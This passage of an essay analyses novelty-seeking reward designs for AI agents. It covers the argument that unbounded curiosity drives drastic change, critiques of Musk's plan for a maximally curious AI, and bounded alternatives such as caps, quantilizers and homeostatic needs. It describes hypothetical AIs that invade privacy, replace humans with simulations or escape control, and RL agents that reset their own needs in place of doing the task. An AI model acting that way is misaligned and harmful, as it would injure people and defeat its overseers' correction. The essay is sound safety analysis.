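Entropy rises by 3.3 bits between the first minute and the tenth, but by only 1 bit in the next ten minutes, because each extra bit requires doubling the number of states. Empowerment is a running total, so it rises in a straight line. The result looks much like the curves from Crafter, although a completely flat line would need further explanation.

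The variety of states may have stopped rising because the game is finite. Lidayan and colleagues defined a state by what the player was facing, what the player was carrying, and any improvement in health, food, water or energy. Under this rule a tree counts the same wherever it stands, so a new map doesn't add new states. The rule is sensible and close to how people see the game, but it makes the number of possible states depend on how many kinds of thing the designers included. Variety might have kept rising under a finer rule, and the researchers warn that their measures are sensitive to how states are defined.

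Running out of new states can't fully explain the programs' behavior, since the adults reached a greater variety of states than any program did. The programs seem to have settled into routines while there was still more to find. Their training encouraged this, because the researchers cut the share of random moves from 100 percent to 1 percent over the first 250,000 steps.

For the human players, achievements are more informative than entropy. Players typically unlocked the easy achievements in roughly the first 100 seconds, then progressed more slowly but steadily. Later achievements require a chain of earlier ones, so they take longer however keen the player is. The players seem to have still wanted new things but had to work harder for them.

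Some children did stop early, including a few who were progressing very rapidly. They are the study's best candidates for players who had had enough of novelty while plenty remained. But the researchers recruited the children at a discovery museum full of other new things, and a child who leaves Crafter for another exhibit has not lost interest in novelty.

Longer sessions in a world where players can invent things would be a different test. *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) describes work at MIT in which AI agents with no goals spent 30 hours at a time on an island. They invented games, built temples and drew mandalas. An agent that invents games can create new states for itself, so a levelling-off there would be harder to blame on the designers. Researchers would still need to count the new activities in each hour to show whether the inventing slowed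 down.

### How fullness would show itself

The experiments with an unexpected second course suggest a way to test whether people can get full of novelty. Researchers could play unfamiliar music to some people for a morning and the same few tunes repeatedly to others, then offer everyone something new of a different kind, such as unfamiliar photographs, and time how long they will wait to see each one. If people can get full of novelty, those who heard the unfamiliar music should be less willing to wait.

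So does Fowler's theory, for a different reason, because the repeated tunes would leave the other listeners starved of change. A third set of people, who had an ordinary morning, would show which explanation was right. These waiting times are invented:

| | After new music | After repeated tunes | After an ordinary morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| If novelty fills people up | 6 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
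| If monotony makes them hungry for change | 10 seconds | 14 seconds | 10 seconds |

The two kinds of listener differ by 4 seconds either way. If the new music lowered interest in photographs, the researchers would have to rule out tiredness by making the repeated tunes as demanding as the new music. They would also want to see a larger drop after four hours of new music than after two.

None of the experiments with monkeys, quiz questions or Crafter included this comparison. The closest thing to evidence of satiation comes from Abir's thesis, where curiosity about unrelated topics was lower, but the rise in curiosity about related topics counts against that interpretation. The monkeys' persistence suggests that if novelty does satiate an animal, it takes many hours, at least when the animal has little else to look at.

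Having people listen to music for a morning could at most reveal satiety that might wear off overnight. Evidence of a lasting limit would have to come from comparing animals or people of the same age who had experienced very different amounts of novelty, because age alone lowers interest in new things. Researchers could raise some mice in cages that change every day and others in cages that never change, then put all of them somewhere new. If the mice from the changing cages explored less, that would be some evidence of a limit, but they might also have become quicker at learning what a new place contains. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would need to keep supplying new places and see whether those mice moved on to the next one as readily as the others.

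## From wanting something new to wanting drastic change

An agent whose appetite for novelty has no limit might still live quietly, like the reader who wants one new novel a week forever. But there is an argument that it would eventually want drastic change, meaning that it would give up or destroy much of what exists now to get something new:

1. Each state loses appeal as the agent gets to know it.
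2. Nothing limits the appeal of states the agent hasn't seen.
3. The agent gets to know near and cheap states first.
4. What is still new therefore lies further and further from present conditions.
5. An agent that can reach those distant states will do so, unless something it values more stands in the way.

The argument holds even if the desire for novelty doesn't grow. Someone who has eaten at every restaurant in town has to travel to the next town to try a new one, though they want no more novelty than before and the food needn't be any stranger.

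### When the agent switches

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1/√*n* on its *n*th visit to a familiar option. It could instead knock down a wall to reach something new, for a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.8, or 0.2 in total. The familiar option's reward falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.2 on the 25th and would be 0.196 on the 26th, so the agent knocks down the wall after 25 visits. If the familiar option's reward is 1/*n*, the agent does so after 5 visits.

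| Cost of the change | Visits before switching, at 1/√*n* | At 1/*n* | At 1/*n*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 or more | Never | Never | Never |

An agent that gets bored faster takes the drastic step sooner, at every cost that it is willing to pay at all.

The bottom row is reassuring only for an agent that looks one step ahead and gets one new state from the change. That agent would avoid a really drastic change, since the penalty would presumably exceed 1. Now suppose the agent plans 1,000 steps ahead and there are 1,000 new states behind the wall, each worth 1. Staying with the familiar option for 1,000 steps would earn about 62 in total, even starting from the first visit. The agent would accept a penalty of up to 938 to get through the wall, and it would go immediately, because it can foresee being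 bored. At 1/*n* it would accept up to about 993.

### Finding novelty nearby

The agent in this example has only one familiar option, which never regains its appeal. Under the recovering bonus of Dyna-Q+, with the constant set to 0.1 as before, a state last visited five steps ago earns the agent 0.1 × √5, or 0.22. An agent that circles five nearby states gets 0.22 at every step after the first lap, so it never has a reason to accept a penalty for a single change worth 0.2. It would still leave for the 1,000 new states even if getting there reduced its reward by 50. With 100 states to circle, though, it would earn as much per step nearby as in the new states, so it would have no reason to leave. Forgetting can keep an agent in familiar states in the same way.

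Nearby things also change without help from the agent. A garden, a newspaper or a talkative neighbour offers something new every day. But new things have to arrive as fast as the agent tires of the old ones. A program that reads the newspaper in one second has the rest of the day to look elsewhere.

Even when an agent has to go further for novelty, it may not have to go much further. Suppose the agent wants 10,000 different states, and states one step apart count as different. If it can vary only one feature, such as its position along a road, the states form a row 10,000 steps long, but if it can vary several features independently, they fit into a much smaller range of each feature.

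| Features the agent can vary | Range of each feature for 10,000 states | For 1,000,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 22 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 4 |

A cook who can use each of ten ingredients in four different amounts can make over a million dishes. Many of them will taste alike, so a diner who ignores small differences will run out of new dishes much sooner than one who notices them. New states therefore usually do get further away eventually, but the distance may grow very slowly.

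On the road, an agent that always moves on to the next new place gets away from its starting point as fast as it can. Each move carries a penalty of 0.01, so the agent ends up 10,000 steps away without ever making a move with a large penalty. If each move also alters the place the agent leaves, the total change may be drastic even though no single step was.

Agents don't always start with what is near, either. An agent that seeks information starts with whatever it expects to learn most from, which may be far away and require a lot of resources. The third premise is false for such an agent, but this doesn't make the agent any safer, because it could take the drastic step first.

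### Endless patterns for almost nothing

Thinking takes few resources, and it can lead to states unlike anything nearby. Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AI safe, suggests that a machine with an undirected curiosity drive might spend eternity running the cellular automaton Rule 110 in its head, finding deeper and deeper patterns and ignoring the physical universe.

Rule 110 is a very simple program. It starts with a row of cells, each black or white, and produces a new row from the old one. A cell in the new row is black if the cell above it, or that cell's right-hand neighbour, is black, unless the cell above and both its neighbours are all black. Writing 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell produces these rows:

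1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111, 110001, ...

Each row is one cell longer than the last, so no row repeats. An agent that counts any difference as new gets the full novelty bonus for every row. The millionth row takes only a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, less than most phone photos.

An agent that seeks information might also keep going. Rule 110 takes a moment to learn, and an ideal agent with unlimited computing power could then work out every row in advance and gain nothing by looking. A real program can't do that. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, given a suitable starting row, can carry out any calculation a computer can, so a program has no general shortcut for predicting what the pattern will eventually do and may always have more to discover.

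This agent tires of every state but never of new ones, and it changes nothing outside its own memory. It is therefore harmless, but also useless to whoever built it. Byrnes raises the case as a problem for designers, who would want the machine to take an interest in people and technology. There is evidence that the brainstem directs human newborns' attention to faces and speech, and Byrnes expects that an AI would need something similar. But a designer who directs a machine's curiosity towards the outside world also takes away its harmless way of satisfying that curiosity.

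Even the daydreaming machine is harmless only if its reward doesn't depend on how fast it makes discoveries. If it gets a reward for every new row, a second computer would double its reward per hour, and covering a continent in computers would raise it much further. It needs a reward that depends on whether it saw something new in the past hour, not on how much.

### What could outweigh the drive

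An agent may care about things other than novelty, and whether those concerns stop it from making a drastic change depends partly on how far ahead it looks. Suppose the change would do one-off damage that the agent counts as a loss of 1,000, then supply novelty worth 1 at every step, and that the agent would gain nothing without it. An agent that looks 500 steps ahead refuses the change, and one that looks 5,000 steps ahead accepts it. An agent that counts every future step equally, without end, would accept any finite one-off loss. With a discount factor of 0.99, all the future novelty is worth at most 100, so the agent refuses.

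But if the damage continues, so that the agent loses 2 at every step for as long as it gains 1 from novelty, it will refuse no matter how far ahead it looks. Caring about people's welfare at every future moment therefore restrains a novelty-seeker much more reliably than a fixed penalty for harming them.

Byrnes argues that a curiosity drive works against whatever else a designer wants an AI to value. In Byrnes's example, an AI deciding whether to rescue someone from a burning house cares about the person but is also curious about what people say and do when they are on fire. Byrnes's worry is whether the AI would be trying to rescue the person at all. The reply that a curious AI would consider more ways of getting the person out doesn't address this, because considering more ways would only make the AI better at rescuing people.

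If the AI values the rescue at 10 and its curiosity at 1, it will rescue the person. The conflict matters more when less is at stake. For example, an AI that values someone's privacy at 0.5 and learning a new secret at 1 will read their diary. Byrnes still thinks an AI probably needs a curiosity drive early in training to become capable at all, though designers might be able to switch it off later.

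### Musk's case for a curious AI

Elon Musk has argued that curiosity would make a powerful AI safer. Fortune (2023) reported that when Musk launched xAI in 2023, the company's stated aim was to build a "good AGI" whose overarching purpose was to understand the universe. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) Musk wanted this AI to be "maximally curious" and expected it to favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He preferred this plan to programming an AI with morality, which would mean deciding whose morality to use. Scott Alexander quotes the plan at length in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023).

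Musk gave a fuller version in 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Elon Musk*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Understanding the universe requires curiosity, and it requires that intelligence continue to exist. An AI with this mission would therefore want intelligence to last and to spread.
2. It would want many kinds of intelligence, not just many copies of one kind.
3. One of the things it would be curious about is what becomes of humanity.
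4. Eliminating people would free up enough resources for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all identical to each other.
5. It would also destroy the information in humanity's future, so the AI would keep people.

Musk considers Mars less interesting than Earth because it has "a bunch of rocks". He doesn't present any of this as certain, and told Patel these are "only probabilities".

Local satiation makes the argument stronger. If the *n*th copy of a robot is worth 1/*n* to the AI, the millionth is worth a millionth, while an unexpected turn in human history might be worth 1. The resources at stake could be very small. Musk says elsewhere in the interview that Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's energy. An AI that could collect the rest would increase its supply by only 0.00000005 percent if it took Earth's share too. An AI that isn't yet sure how interesting people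 are also has a good reason to wait, because it could remove them later but might not be able to bring them back.

That figure applies only to an AI that already draws on most of the Sun's output. An AI still confined to Earth would find nearly all its metal, factories and power stations in places where people live. Keeping people would then mean giving up much of what it could use, so the argument is weakest at the beginning, when people would most need protection.

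Patel doubted that people would be the most interesting thing an AI could have. We may be more interesting than rocks, but the AI could turn us into something even more interesting, or build a million different kinds of robot. Musk's fourth step compares people with identical robots, but each of a million designs would be new. Musk's answer about variety might still give the AI a reason to keep some humans alongside the robots. Patel agreed that the AI might leave humans on Earth while the robots spread to other stars.

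Patel also pointed out that humans try to understand the universe without spreading chimpanzees across it. Musk replied that people have set up protected areas for chimpanzees when they could have exterminated them. Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for. Musk thought that an AI "with the right values" would want human civilisation to expand, and promised to emphasise this to Grok, xAI's chatbot. But then the AI would protect people because someone had taught it to, which is close to the programmed morality that curiosity was supposed to replace.

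### Interesting to whom, and for how long

Alexander replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually come to harm. An AI that finds people interesting might find their suffering more interesting than their happiness, or might keep half of them miserable as a control group. Scientists have built colonies of contented rats, observed the results, and then returned to testing how long rats would struggle before drowning.

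An AI with the kind of local satiation seen in the rats might want humans to flourish while that is new to it, and then want to see something else. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of watching people do well, it might prefer to try intelligent lizards.

Musk could answer that humanity keeps changing, so the AI would never lose interest in it. Whether that is right depends on what the AI wants to know. An agent that wants to see what happens next can watch people for as long as they surprise it. An agent that wants to learn the laws behind events may eventually know as much as it wants about how people behave, and the details of their lives would then be like the random symbols on a screen. xAI's stated aim of understanding the universe sounds more like the second agent's goal.

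People might also produce surprises too slowly to keep an AI occupied. If each of 8 billion people did one thing a day that the AI couldn't have predicted, that would be about 93,000 surprises a second. An AI able to take in a million new things a second would be occupied for about 9 percent of its time. It would have to look elsewhere for novelty the other 91 percent of the time, though it could do so without harming anyone.

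Simulation is a bigger problem for Musk's argument, which seems to give an AI more reason to preserve information about people than to preserve the people themselves. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals as an inconvenience and run simulations of them instead. It would then have both the information about humanity and Earth's share of the sunlight. An unlimited appetite makes this worse, because the agent would want that sunlight however little it added.

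If the AI wanted an exact record of what real people would have gone on to do, a defender could reasonably say that no simulation would reproduce it and that leaving people alone may be the easiest way to find out. But Alexander suggests that the AI might be satisfied with something much cruder, like the residents of the computer game *SimCity*, who have few traits besides preferences about traffic. Simulations this simple could protect the world from a curious AI while also removing one of the AI's reasons to keep people in it.

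Alexander also doubts that anyone could build a maximally curious AI on purpose, because several different goals can earn an AI the same rewards during training. An AI might earn full marks by uncovering Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. Alexander imagines several goals that this record wouldn't rule out:

- It might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, the easiest way would be to empty the solar system.
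- It might be curious only about things that already exist, and ban people from having children because children make the world harder to keep track of.
- It might measure interest by complexity. Random noise is more complex than people on some mathematical definitions, so it might replace people with noise.

The last of these is a larger version of the noisy-television problem, and designers can avoid it by rewarding learning instead of surprise. The other two are harder to test for, because the AI would behave well until it had the power to do otherwise.

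These scenarios are speculative, and Alexander calls the essay "a bit overdramatic". They show that an AI could find people interesting and still treat them in almost any way, from keeping them in a nature reserve to studying them in a laboratory, but they don't show that a curious AI would probably harm people. Alexander doesn't object to an AI that wants to understand the universe, as long as its safety doesn't depend on that alone.

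### What xAI says now

Musk still considers curiosity important for AI. Newsio's *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI* (2025) reports that he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that the three were truth, beauty and curiosity. The company's own documents emphasize truth.

SpaceX, which Musk also runs, acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors, describes Grok as a "truth-seeking" model and defines truth seeking as the pursuit of "what is objectively true about reality", grounded in evidence and logic. The definition doesn't mention curiosity. SpaceXAI's web page *Understand the Universe* keeps the original mission as its title, but it presents AI as a tool for researchers and doesn't claim that curiosity will protect anyone.

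Seeking truth in this sense doesn't require a drive for novelty. An AI could answer every question as accurately as possible without wanting to look for more questions. The argument from novelty to drastic change wouldn't apply to such an AI, but it would also lack Musk's reason for keeping people, and accuracy alone doesn't give it another. Patel pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries while working for those governments.

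In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, xAI (2026) says it plans to prevent people from losing control of its models by overseeing them, training them not to deceive or flatter, testing them in closed environments and monitoring them after release. These precautions are fairly standard and don't rely on the model finding people interesting.

They do rely on people staying in charge, which Musk doesn't expect. He told Patel that humans won't control something vastly more intelligent than they are, so the best they can do is try to give it the right values. In August 2026, Musk told staff at Cursor, a software company that SpaceX had bought, that AI will inevitably become impossible to control and that SpaceX's AI division must therefore build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objects that if nobody can control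 it, it shouldn't matter who gets there first. One answer, suggested by the interview, is that whoever builds the AI chooses the values it starts with.

But that answer provides no way to correct mistakes. Alexander recommended building an AI that follows orders, because Musk could then order it to be maximally curious and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. An AI that was curious from the start and that nobody could control would have no reason to stop.

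## Novelty rewards with a limit built in

A designer could give a curious machine a reason to stop by building a limit into its reward. Some limits restrict how much novelty the machine seeks in total, while others restrict how quickly it seeks novelty or how far it will go for a single new thing.

### A cap on the total

The satiable agent described earlier gains 0.02 from each of its first fifty new states and nothing from any later one. If its memory is perfect, it stops at fifty.

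Now suppose that each time the agent records a new state, there is a 1 percent chance that it had been there before and didn't recognise the place. Once it has recorded fifty, the chance that all of them were new is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. If the true number is still below fifty, another new state is worth 0.02, so the agent expects to gain from visiting one more.

| New states recorded | Chance that at least 50 were really new | Expected gain from one more |
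|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5% | 0.0078 |
| 51 | 90.8% | 0.0018 |
| 52 | 98.5% | 0.0003 |
| 53 | 99.8% | 0.00004 |

Imperfect memory keeps the expected gain above zero, so the drive is still bounded but can no longer be fully satisfied. With no other source of reward, the agent will keep adding new states or checking its old ones forever. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) mentions a machine with a capped desire for paperclips that might "obsessively count" the ones it has. A powerful machine could use a lot of resources to make sure it has enough, perhaps by building better sensors and backup memories.

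Giving the agent something else to do largely solves this problem. If it earns 0.001 for each step of rest, it stops seeking new states after 52. By then it could gain only about 0.00035 from all further novelty, so no scheme for getting more is worth giving up even one step of rest. Choosing the right cap is harder. The designer has to guess how many new states the job will need, because once the agent stops, it will ignore the next one even if it would have been useful.

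Armstrong also considers an agent that *satisfices*, meaning that it searches until an option is good enough and then stops. For this agent, an option is good enough once the expected total reaches a target, so it doesn't need to be certain. With a target of nine paperclips, it can stop when it is 90 percent sure of having made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. A novelty-seeker with a target of 49 new states could stop after recording 50, since it would expect 49.5 of those records to be right.

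But the agent can reach the target in any way it likes. Armstrong argues that one easy way is to become a maximiser, which always takes the action with the highest expected total. On average a maximiser does at least as well as a satisficer, so the switch is a good way to meet the target.

A commenter called BruceyB gives an example in which a satisficer can meet her target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally wants an expected total of nine paperclips and enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can turn down to get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. If she becomes a maximiser before the toss, she would turn down the nine and get ten, which raises her expected total to her target of (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

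Another commenter attributes the problem to what the agent caps. Armstrong's satisficer caps its *expected* total, so it would accept one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of getting 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because that gamble has an expected total of ten. An agent that caps every possible outcome at nine would value the same gamble at almost nothing, and would have no reason to become an agent that seeks more than nine. But this second agent is the one that keeps counting, because it may never be sure enough of its total, so the designer has to choose between that problem and the risk of wild gambles.

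Requiring the agent to stay above its target forever doesn't help. As a reply to Armstrong's essay points out, the agent could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, because no new information could then lower its expectations.

### Choosing from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed limiting how unusual an agent's choices can be. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the design, which Taylor calls a *quantilizer*. Applied to novelty, it works like this:

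1. Start with a list of possible actions and the probability that a person would take each one.
2. Rank the actions by how much novelty they would bring.
3. Choose at random from the top 10 percent.

Suppose a person is equally likely to spend a day in a town in any of a thousand ways, with novelty scores from 1 to 1,000. Knocking down a wall to see what is behind it scores 1,000. A maximiser always knocks down the wall, while the person does so one time in a thousand and the quantilizer one time in a hundred. The quantilizer still gets most of the available novelty, with an average score of 950.5, compared with 500.5 for the person.

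The agent is at most ten times as likely as the person to take any given action. If no action counts as negative damage, the agent's expected damage is therefore at most ten times the person's. For an agent that chooses from the top 1 percent, it could be up to a hundred times the person's. MIRI also suggests that a quantilizer would avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if people very rarely do this.

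This guarantee limits the harm the agent is likely to do with one choice, but the agent never has enough novelty, so it keeps choosing and the risks add up. If it spends a hundred days in the town, the chance that it knocks down the wall at some point is about 63 percent. Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary human actions tend to have very good or very bad results. If people often knock down walls, copying them offers little protection.

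Forethought, a research organisation, describes training a quantilizer as an open problem. A rough substitute is to draw ten actions that a person might take and choose the most novel. This also makes no action more than ten times as likely as it would be for a person, but it still requires a good model of what people do.

### When a state counts as known

Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the learning program R-MAX in 2002. It divides the actions available in each state into known and unknown. It assumes that an unknown action leads to the highest possible reward from then on, so it tends to try that action. Once it has tried the action a set number of times, it counts the action as known and replaces the assumption with the results it has recorded.

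A world of 100 states with two actions in each has 200 state-action pairs. If an action becomes known after 50 tries, the program stops exploring after at most 200 × 50 = 10,000 tries. It may stop sooner, because it ignores unknown actions once it has found something that gives the maximum reward. From then on, it does whatever is best according to its records.

An agent can fully satisfy this drive. R-MAX also has no incentive to keep checking that it has explored enough, because it gets no reward for having explored. The count of 50 only determines when it stops being optimistic.

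The drawback of this certainty is that the program can miss things. If a door opens on only one try in fifty, it has a 36 percent chance of staying shut for all 50 tries, in which case the program treats it as permanently closed. R-MAX also misses changes that happen after the last try, so if a shortcut opens the next day, it will keep taking the long way round. A designer could reset the counts every night so that the program explores again, but then it could make up to 10,000 exploratory tries every day, and its lifetime total would have no limit.

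R-MAX also doesn't account for the danger of untried actions. Even if one of the 200 would destroy the program, R-MAX assigns that action the maximum reward until the program tries it.

The larger problem is that the list of states has to be finite. In an endless corridor, every new state adds two actions and therefore 100 tries. Suppose the highest possible reward is 1 per step, and the program has already found a task that gives 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, it estimates the value of doing the task forever at 50 and the value of an unknown action one step away at 99, so it explores. When it finishes one stretch of corridor, the next unknown action is again one step away, so it never goes back to the task.

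Even in a closed space, the limit rises if the program learns to detect smaller differences. If it can detect differences half as large in each of three dimensions, the limit goes from 10,000 tries to about 80,000.

### Curiosity that ends with an answer

*Specific curiosity* is the desire to know one particular thing, and it ends when the person finds out. Someone who reads a detective story to find out whether the butler did it doesn't need to read the solution twice. Ady, Shariff and colleagues argue in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) that this kind of curiosity would be useful in machines.

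They take an example from a Father Brown story by G. K. Chesterton, in which dark fluid has splashed on a white wall. A reader can wonder how it got there without any idea of the answer. From the question alone, the reader knows where to look, since they could turn the page or ask someone who knows the story. They can also recognise the answer, which is that two clergymen threw soup at the wall. That ends the reader's curiosity about the splash, though they may immediately wonder why clergymen would throw soup.

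Each question therefore ends, but nothing limits the number of questions. Ady and colleagues distinguish the end of a single question from "knowledge satiation", Murayama's term for the feeling of completely understanding a topic. They don't claim that their design produces knowledge satiation.

They also report that few experiments have tested whether an answer ends curiosity. In one, people saw a blurred picture, and those who then saw the clear version reported less curiosity than those who didn't. In another, Fastrich and Murayama gave some people the answer to a trivia question and withheld it from others, a comparison that the quiz study by Abir and Shohamy lacked. The two groups were about equally curious about the next, unrelated question, which gives no sign that getting one answer reduces the desire for another. A single trivia answer may be too little to have a measurable effect,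 though.

Whether the questions run out depends partly on how many new ones each answer raises. If each answer raises 0.9 new questions on average, a single question leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, counting the original. At 0.99 the expected total is 100, and at 1 or more it is infinite. Even below 1, the questions may never run out if the agent also goes looking for new ones.

Ady and colleagues want the agent to look for something new to be curious about once its curiosity is satisfied, like a reader who finishes a novel and goes straight back to the bookshop. They built a simple program that moves around a grid, where some places make it curious about a target elsewhere. It goes to the target when curious, and over time it learns to prefer the places that make it curious. A designer could leave out this preference, and the program would then satisfy whatever curiosity happened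 to arise and stop. But it would also never learn which places are likely to make it curious again.

The agent also needs a standard for deciding when it knows the answer. Ady and colleagues describe someone who steps on a floorboard, hears an odd noise, and steps on it again to check whether their weight caused it. Suppose the person starts out undecided, and each noise is twice as likely if their weight is the cause. After five noises, they can be 97 percent sure, and after ten, 99.9 percent. A person who required complete certainty would never stop testing, like the machine that counts its paperclips.

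This design also doesn't limit what the agent will do to answer a question. An agent curious about what would happen if a dam broke could still break one to find out, even if doing so once would satisfy its curiosity.

### A need that refills

Hunger keeps returning throughout life, but it limits how much we eat each day. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) turns this kind of need into a reward that a program can learn from. It starts with a set point, such as a normal body temperature or blood sugar level. The *drive* measures how far the body is from its set point, and is zero when the body is at that point. An event's reward is how much it reduces the drive, so an event that increases the drive has a negative reward.

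Their theory covers bodily needs, and they leave novelty for future work. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave a program a need for new views that works the same way. The need runs from 0 (satisfied) to 1, and the drive is the square of the need. In one version, the need grows by 1/160 at every step, and each new view reduces it by 0.1.

If the need is 0.5, a new view lowers it to 0.4, which earns a reward of 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. The same view earns 0.19 when the need is 1, but only 0.01 when the need is 0.1. Novelty therefore earns a program more reward when it has been deprived of it, which matches Fowler's theory that deprived animals want novelty more.

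The total reward can't exceed the starting drive, for the same reason that total information gain can't exceed the starting entropy. If the drive starts at *D*₀, the rewards are *D*₀ − *D*₁, *D*₁ − *D*₂ and so on. When the rewards are added, the intermediate drives cancel, leaving *D*₀ minus the final drive, which can't be below zero.

The limit on information gain failed when someone kept changing the positions of the switches, because the agent lost no reward when its uncertainty rose overnight. Here the agent loses reward every time its need increases, so restoring the need doesn't raise the limit.

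Keramati and Gutkin compare the undiscounted total reward to the height lost on a hill walk, which depends only on where the walk starts and ends. An agent that doesn't discount could let itself starve for most of its life as long as it ended up fed. With discounting, the total is *D*₀ minus a share of the drive at every later step, so the agent does best by reducing its drive early and keeping it low.

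The ceiling limits the agent's total reward but not how many new views it seeks. The need grows by 1/160 per step and one new view reduces it by 0.1, so one new view every 16 steps keeps the need steady. That is 62,500 new views in a million steps, and the number keeps growing as long as the agent lives. If the need starts at 0.5, the total reward never exceeds 0.25.

A low ceiling also limits the penalty an agent will accept. In the earlier example with a wall, an agent with an ordinary novelty bonus would accept a penalty of up to 938 to reach 1,000 new states. An agent with a single need that can't rise above 1 would never accept a penalty of more than 1, however many new states lie behind the wall and however far ahead it plans. Removing the need completely is worth only 1 to the agent, even if the need would otherwise stay at its maximum for the agent's whole life. This makes a refilling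 need much safer than a novelty bonus, provided the designer sets the penalties for serious harm well above 1.

The limit on pace is softer, because Metoyer's need can't fall below zero. Extra views do no harm, and an agent with nothing else to do gains very slightly by looking at something new at every step. In Keramati and Gutkin's version, overshooting the set point is punished, like eating when already full. If the need for novelty could fall below zero, the agent would lose reward for a new view whenever the need was below 0.05. It would then keep to about one new view every 16 steps, but it might also avoid an unfamiliar room that it had to cross to do its job.

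The pace can also increase. If each new view came to relieve only 0.05 of the need, the agent would want one every eight steps. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an animal whose portions of food shrank from 1 gram to an eighth of a gram, and it responded with a burst of activity and then a permanently faster rate. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes an extension with a movable set point that reproduces the escalating drug use of cocaine addicts. The rate stays fixed only if both the set point and the satisfaction from each new thing stay fixed.

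Adding an ordinary bonus removes the limit on total reward. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin gave especially tasty food a fixed extra reward that doesn't depend on hunger, and their simulated animals ate past the set point. If an agent got an extra 0.01 for every new view, the 62,500 views in a million steps would add 625 to its total. Yoshida and colleagues suggest rewarding an agent for reaching unexplored states to help it find what it needs. That may well help, but the combined reward is bounded only if the exploration rewards are too.

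### When the agent can reset its own needs

Metoyer tested whether a ceiling on the novelty reward would keep a program working on its task. The program played two small grid games in which it sees only the 7 × 7 block of squares in front of it. In DoorKey, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The faster it finishes, the more it earns, up to 1 point.

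The program also had three needs, each starting at 0.5 and growing at every step. New views relieved one, picking things up relieved another, and opening doors relieved the third. The starting drive was 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so the program could earn at most 0.75 from its needs in a game.

Metoyer then changed one button in the game. It normally does nothing, but in half of the runs pressing it set all three needs to zero. The programs learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, over 2 million steps. A run counted as solved if the program succeeded at least 90 percent of the time near the end of training.

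The reset button reduced the number of DoorKey runs that solved the game from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80. In KeyCorridor, the number fell from 20 of 20 to none.

A program could earn more reward by finishing the game than by giving up on it. A program that never reaches the goal gets nothing for the task, so it can't earn more than 0.75 however often it resets its needs. Metoyer worked out the shortest solution for 200 layouts of each game and added up what a program would earn by following it. In the versions with a reset button, pressing it once or twice and then finishing the game earned at least 1.46 on every layout, while the programs that failed earned about 0.7. This comparison assumes a player who can see the whole grid, so it doesn't show exactly how well a program with a partial view could do, but the gap is large.

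The programs didn't become skilled at pressing the button either. Most of their choices were close to random. With needs growing at 1/160 per step, they pressed the button on 6 to 10 percent of steps, compared with 14 percent for a program choosing at random among its seven actions. They picked up the key in most games but opened the door in only about one game in six.

Metoyer suggests that random play was already good enough, though this remains untested. A program that presses buttons at random resets its needs every few steps and collects nearly all of the 0.75, most of it from the first press. By a second press 16 steps later, each need has grown to only 0.1, so that press gives 3 × 0.1² = 0.03, which only recovers what the program lost as the needs grew. The task reward is larger, but a random player seldom reaches the goal, so it has few chances to learn how. All but one of the 80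 programs reached the goal at some point, but few learned to do so reliably, so in most cases the button seems to have prevented learning rather than undone it.

Charging for each press solved the problem. The table shows DoorKey runs with needs that grew by 1/160 per step.

| Cost per press | Runs solved, out of 20 | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
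| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0% |

Metoyer had predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would succeed with a penalty of 0.1 for using the reset button. The programs did learn more slowly with that penalty than programs with no button. Penalizing the button's use also requires the designer to know about the button. A program that finds its own way to reset its needs, perhaps by tampering with a sensor, would avoid the penalty.

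In the same DoorKey setting, programs with no needs solved 11 of 20 runs, and programs with needs but no button solved all 20. So needs helped when there was no button, but programs that could use the button to satisfy their needs did worse than programs with no needs.

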